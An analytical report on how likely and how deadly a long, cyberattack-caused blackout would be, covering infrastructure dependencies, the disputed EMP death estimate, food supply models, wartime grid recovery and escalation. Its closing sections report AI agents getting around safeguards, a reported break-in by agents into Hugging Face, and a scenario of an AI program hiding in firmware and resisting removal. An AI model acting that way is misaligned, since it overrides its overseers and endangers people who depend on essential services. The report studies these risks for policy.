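| Power | Gas and other fuel, cooling water, contact between control rooms and crews | Every other service, once its reserves run out |
| Fuel | Electricity for refineries, pipelines and pumps | Backup generators, repair trucks and deliveries |
| Water | Electricity for pumps, deliveries of treatment chemicals | Hospitals, firefighting, sewage and some power stations |
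| Communications | Electricity, or fuel for generators | Emergency calls, card payments and repair work |
| Food | Electricity for refrigeration and processing, fuel for farm machinery and trucks, clean water | People's health, within days or weeks |

Some of these links form circles. Many power stations burn natural gas, for example, and some gas facilities run on electricity. During the Texas freeze of 2021, utilities cut power to save the grid and unknowingly switched off gas facilities that supplied power stations.

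Such circular dependencies can make small delays grow. Suppose a phone network has generator fuel for four days, and crews need three days to reopen the local fuel depot with working phones or eight days without. If the crews start at once, they finish on day three and the phones never fail. If they start two days late, the phones fail when the job is two-thirds done, and the crews finish toward the end of day seven, nearly four days later than if they had started at once.

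Nobody knows how large this effect would be in a real national blackout. According to Skinner, the council's report found little understanding of how services depend on one another or how long each could run without electricity. But crews can break most of these circular dependencies with a little power or fuel from elsewhere. For example, a tanker of diesel can restart a depot, which can then supply many other sites. Recovery could fail completely only if no region, at home or abroad, could provide that help.

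### The claim that nine in ten Americans would die

The most alarming estimate is that a long blackout would kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. It comes from the debate about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can damage electronics across a very wide area. The Washington Examiner's *New worries about apocalyptic EMP attacks give congressional committee fresh life* traces the estimate to a July 2008 congressional hearing at which the chairman of a commission on the EMP threat testified.

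In the transcript of the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a novel, *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack shuts down infrastructure across the country. A year later, 90% of the population is dead and New York City has 25,000 survivors. When Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, William Graham, the commission's chairman, replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

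Graham added that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure. His only argument for the figure was that the remaining 10%, or 30 million people, was probably about as many as a "basically rural economy" could support.

Bartlett took the estimate from the novel. Graham then endorsed it in his own words, but supported it with a rough comparison, not a calculation of how people would die. The Washington Examiner's *EMP threat needs to be taken seriously* (2017), a reply to a critic, nonetheless calls it "completely false" that the estimate comes from the novel, and quotes Graham's answer as proof.

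Others linked to the commission have given different figures. According to Power Magazine, former CIA director James Woolsey told senators that the commission's 2008 report contained two estimates, including one that two-thirds of Americans would die within a year or so. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a speaker named Wood, who put the commission's estimate of deaths in the tens of millions, "perhaps a great deal more", if the power stayed off for over a year. He said the country would miss a harvest and have only what it had in the 1880s.

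Those comparisons with the past suggest more survivors than Graham allowed for. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but 50 million in 1880 and 76 million in 1900, when very few farms had electricity and the country still exported grain. But Americans in 1900 had steam railways, millions of working horses and skills that few people have now, so we can't infer from those populations how many people could survive a sudden loss of modern technology.

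The estimate also implies a death rate far above anything on record. If 270 million out of 300 million people died in a year, the rate would be about 2,500 deaths per million person-days without power, compared with 5 to 22 in past blackouts. At those past rates, a year-long blackout of the whole country would kill between 550,000 and 2.4 million people. The real toll would probably be higher, because past victims had outside help, but it would reach 270 million only if almost nothing worked and almost no help arrived.

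Bartlett and Graham assumed something close to that. In the scenario they discussed, the pulse destroys the controllers in substations and the large transformers, stops most cars and cuts off nearly all communications. Even an EMP attack might not do that much damage. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, concluded in 2019 that a single high-altitude explosion could black out several states but probably not the whole country.

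### Farming without electricity or industry

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much food people could grow after such a disaster. Much of this work comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates what crop yields would be if a worldwide failure of electricity grids stopped most industry.

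Researchers used a statistical model to relate crop yields around 2010 to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil, on a fine grid covering the world's farmland. They then reduced the farming inputs to what might remain after the disaster and calculated the new yields.

In the first year, farmers would still have machinery, since the world's stored diesel could supply their usual needs for about 16 months if all of it went to farming. But electric irrigation pumps would stop, and fertiliser supplies would fall by nearly 90%. From the second year, they would have no machinery, artificial fertiliser or pesticides.

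| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

These are world averages. In the second phase, yields fall by nearly 48% in North America and by about 44% in Europe, while some places lose up to 75%. Africa loses only about 26%, because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs.

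The estimates are rough. The model compares regions that use different amounts of fertiliser and machinery, and those regions may differ in other ways. It predicts, for instance, that rice yields would rise without pesticides. It also fits low yields poorly, and low yields are what it has to predict here. Moersdorf and colleagues think they probably underestimated the losses, because they had no suitable data on modern crop varieties.

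Yield per hectare also doesn't measure how much land people could farm. The model assumes one draft animal for every five hectares. American corn alone covers about 36 million hectares, so farmers would need about seven million trained cattle, with ploughs and harnesses, and few of today's cattle have done draft work.

If farmers could work the land, however, half the usual harvest could still contain enough calories for everyone. Americans grow roughly 380 million tonnes of corn a year, most of which becomes animal feed or ethanol. A 48% loss would leave more than 5,000 calories a day per American from corn alone, and a 75% loss would leave about 2,800. The harder problems would be keeping people alive until the harvest and then moving, milling and sharing the grain without normal transport.

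In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a model of food supplies that links five kinds of infrastructure, using Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. The model predicts that a cyberattack on the US grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, but that sharing food fairly might prevent famine. If recovery from an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attack took a year, famine could be widespread.

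ALLFED's researchers have also published more hopeful results. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) concluded that methods that don't need industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger et al., 2016) found that nearly everyone could also have water, shelter and medical care in the short and medium term. These studies show what might be physically possible, which may be more than frightened people and damaged governments would manage. They are also not independent of each other, since David Denkenberger worked on all of them.

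### What a cyberattack would have to do

Moersdorf and colleagues list a globally coordinated cyberattack as one of four possible causes of their scenario, along with EMP, solar storms and an extreme pandemic. They acknowledge that real attacks on grids have been limited in scope, and they don't explain how hackers could cause a worldwide collapse. The table compares their assumptions with those behind the EMP claim and GovAI's $100 billion attack.

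| | EMP claim | Farming without industry | GovAI's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area without power | The whole United States | Most of the world | About 100 million Americans |
| Duration | A year | More than a year | About a week |
| Damage | Transformers, controllers and many vehicles | Enough to stop most industry | Broken grid equipment, or a cascading blackout that attackers prolong |
| Outside help | Almost none | None | Other states and countries |

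Graham told Congress that a widespread cyberattack, like an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), might have catastrophic consequences. He also explained why an EMP could do more damage than an ordinary blackout. In the 2003 blackout, the grid's protective systems prevented damage, but an EMP could destroy those systems and leave transformers and switches exposed. It would do this in an instant, regardless of which company owned each substation or what software it used.

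Hackers would have to achieve the same result at many different sites on all three main US grids, and keep fuel, transport and communications from recovering for months. To create the conditions in the farming study, they would need to do this in most industrial countries at once, including their own. Large transformers can take years to replace, but attackers would have to break a large share of them before the shortage could stop a whole country from recovering.

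Software that nobody could remove might also block recovery. In one scenario in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, an AI program hides in backups and in firmware, the basic software built into a device. Wiping a computer's disk may not remove such a program. Crews could replace the infected devices, but if millions needed replacing at once, factories might need months or years to make enough. Even so, staff could run some equipment by hand while they waited, and factories in unaffected countries could keep working.

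### How power systems have recovered from war

Wars provide the best evidence on whether people can restore power after an enemy has tried to stop them. In May 1999 NATO dropped carbon filaments on electrical equipment in Serbia, causing short circuits but destroying little. About 70% of the country lost power, but engineers restored most of it within a day or so. NATO attacked the grid again and later used explosives. A cyberattack that left equipment intact would resemble the filament attack.

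Ukraine has recovered from much worse. On November 23, 2022, Russian missiles blacked out most of the country, and by the next day crews had started to restore power in every region. In the spring of 2024, strikes destroyed or disabled about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, around half of what Ukraine needs at its winter peak. Many people had power for only part of the day, but the grid kept working. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas et al., 2025) draws lessons for other countries from this resilience.

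Ukraine had help that a blacked-out continent would lack. It could import electricity from the European Union, and other countries sent it transformers and generators. Its air defences also protected some sites, and it had time to improve between attacks. But Russia was attacking its equipment with missiles, while hackers would have to do their damage through software.

Iraq in 1991 is a more worrying case. Allied bombing during the Gulf War cut its electricity output to about 4% of the pre-war level. By May, more than two months after the fighting with the allies stopped, output had recovered to only about a quarter of the pre-war level. Water treatment and sewage pumping failed, and diseases such as cholera and typhoid spread. A study published in 1992 estimated that more than 46,900 extra children died from January to August 1991. In a population of about 18 million, that is roughly 2,600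 deaths per million people, several times the rate in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria.

The blackout was only one cause of those deaths, along with bombing, an uprising and trade sanctions. Surveys after 2003 also found a much smaller rise in child deaths in the 1990s than earlier surveys had. Still, the case suggests that people die at much higher rates when power and clean water fail together and little help arrives. It doesn't support the claim that most of a population would die, because the great majority of Iraqis survived even though the country lost nearly all its electricity and was under sanctions.

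### How a cyberattack could start a war

A blackout that killed thousands could lead the country attacked to retaliate with bombs or missiles. The attacker might then strike back, and each side might expect the other to go further. Nuclear powers have deliberately left open how they would respond. In 2018 the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a "significant" non-nuclear attack, such as one on civilian infrastructure. Since 2020, Russia's policy has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy disrupts sites that Russian nuclear forces need to respond.

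Attacks on military warning systems are especially dangerous because some satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A country that hacked them to gain an advantage in a conventional war might seem to be preparing a nuclear strike. James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher, pointed out in 2018 that even spying could have this effect, because a victim who finds an intruder in a warning system can't easily tell whether the intruder means to read data or disable the system. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might launch nuclear weapons first.

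An intruder might also create a false alarm. In November 1979 a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. Both times, officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. That check would be weaker if an attacker corrupted several sources of information in the same way, though this would be much harder than causing a single error.

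AI could make such mistakes more likely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that war could become more likely if it is hard to tell who is behind an AI-driven attack. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), experts who met in July 2025 concluded that even AI agents that can work alone only for short periods could create new problems of control, escalation and attribution.

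Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear powers' public statements suggest a shared preference for keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. But AI could still be used in the systems leaders rely on to determine whether an attack is under way, which is where Inglis saw the danger.

The chance of nuclear war would have to be very small before one could ignore it. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. If a week-long blackout affecting 100 million Americans had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting one, it would add 10,000 deaths to the expected toll, about as many as the blackout itself might cause. A one-in-100 chance would add a million. Nobody can measure this chance, so it is better to report the harm from war separately than to hide a guess about it in an estimate for blackouts.

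### Why cyberattacks have rarely escalated

So far, countries have seldom answered hacking with military force. Iran did not respond militarily to Stuxnet, and Western governments answered NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

Hacking can substitute for force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled an air strike, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. Hacking also seems to have little effect on the intensity of fighting already under way. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared cyberattacks with violence on the ground in Ukraine and Syria, and reported in 2019 that neither side's hacking had led to a detectable military response.

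People also seem to judge hacking less harshly than other attacks that do the same damage. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to have their country retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack with identical effects.

This evidence gives good reason to think that a typical cyberattack won't start a war, but it is much weaker for the worst attacks. Most past attacks did limited damage that victims could repair, and attackers could easily deny many of them. None cut off 100 million people or killed thousands. In a crisis that severe, leaders would face far more public anger than a survey can create, and they might fear that missiles would follow.

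### Who would attempt the worst case

Fear of war also helps prevent such an attack. GovAI thinks this fear restrains leading states outside active conflict, and that these states may already be able to carry out an attack causing $100 billion in damage. It is therefore unsure whether giving them better AI would increase the risk at all.

Bartlett's testimony contains an unusual example of this reasoning. He recalled meeting Russian officials in Vienna in 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. One of them, the former ambassador Vladimir Lukin, said that if Russia wanted to hurt the United States "with no fear of retaliation", it could use an EMP to shut down the power grid for six months or so. Russia had the weapons and was in a serious dispute with the United States, but did not use them.

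States can also get much of what they want from smaller attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations describes several situations short of open war in which a state might attack the US grid, such as an attempt to discredit the government. A short blackout could do that. The two state-backed groups modelled in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* prepare access for use in a future crisis and limit the damage they do to avoid full retaliation. Permanently destroying a grid would be a poor bargaining tool because the attacker could no longer offer to spare it.

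#### Groups that want destruction

The threat of retaliation is less likely to deter a group that has no territory or whose members expect to die. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that terrorists and other small groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure, and that AI could help them do it. Some groups have wanted to cause mass death. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had a lot of money and members trained as scientists, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the sect had hoped.

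Even a small chance of success could matter if many such groups tried. Suppose five states could carry out a severe attack and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. That would mean one attack every 200 years on average. If AI helped destructive groups make five attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, they would succeed once every 20 years on average.

But a 1% chance is probably far too high, because the attack would have to hit dozens or hundreds of sites and obstruct repairs for months. A group with AI capable of that might also choose another weapon.

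#### States already at war

Attackers have less reason to hold back in wartime because they are already suffering retaliation or expect to soon. Hayden told Axios that an unprecedented attack could come from Russia, which was "more desperate" than China. The Tech for Humanity Lab (2026), which studied attacks on industrial systems in the war in Ukraine, judged that Russia is trying to make such attacks a normal part of cyberwarfare. It also found a large gap in ability between Russian state hackers, who ran sustained and sophisticated campaigns, and pro-Russian groups outside the government, which had limited skill and attacked whatever they could reach.

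A long blackout is most plausible in a war between nuclear powers. The attacker could bomb substations after hackers had disabled them, shoot at repair crews and stop ships from delivering new transformers. Allies might have no equipment to spare. Hacking would then be one cause of the lasting damage, but probably not the main one. Even in such a war, each side would still have some reason for restraint, because the other could make its losses much worse.

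#### AI agents that nobody can deter

The threat of retaliation wouldn't deter an AI agent acting without instructions, and the agent might not recognise its actions as harmful. The experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists cited the Morris worm of 1988 as an early loss of control. A graduate student had written it to spread quietly, but a design error made it copy itself so often that it disabled thousands of computers. The experts also warned that some kinds of training could teach agents to get around safeguards that interfere with a task. At the time, such behaviour had appeared only in controlled experiments, but a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

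An AI agent whose only goal is to finish a task would have little reason to attack hundreds of utilities, and even less to fight repair crews for months, unless repairs would interrupt the task. *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes an infrastructure program that continues its assigned work without detecting that it is undermining essential services, and resists removal when people disconnect systems. That scenario makes it plausible that an AI would keep resisting repairs without any hostile motive, but it assumes that operators have already installed the program across the country's infrastructure.

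Nakasone's fear of an accidental outage is more troubling, because even a state deterred from attacking might already have given the agent access to the victim's systems. The state could limit the damage by telling the victim what the agent had done and how to remove it, but it would have to admit to the break-in while the victim was deciding whether to retaliate.
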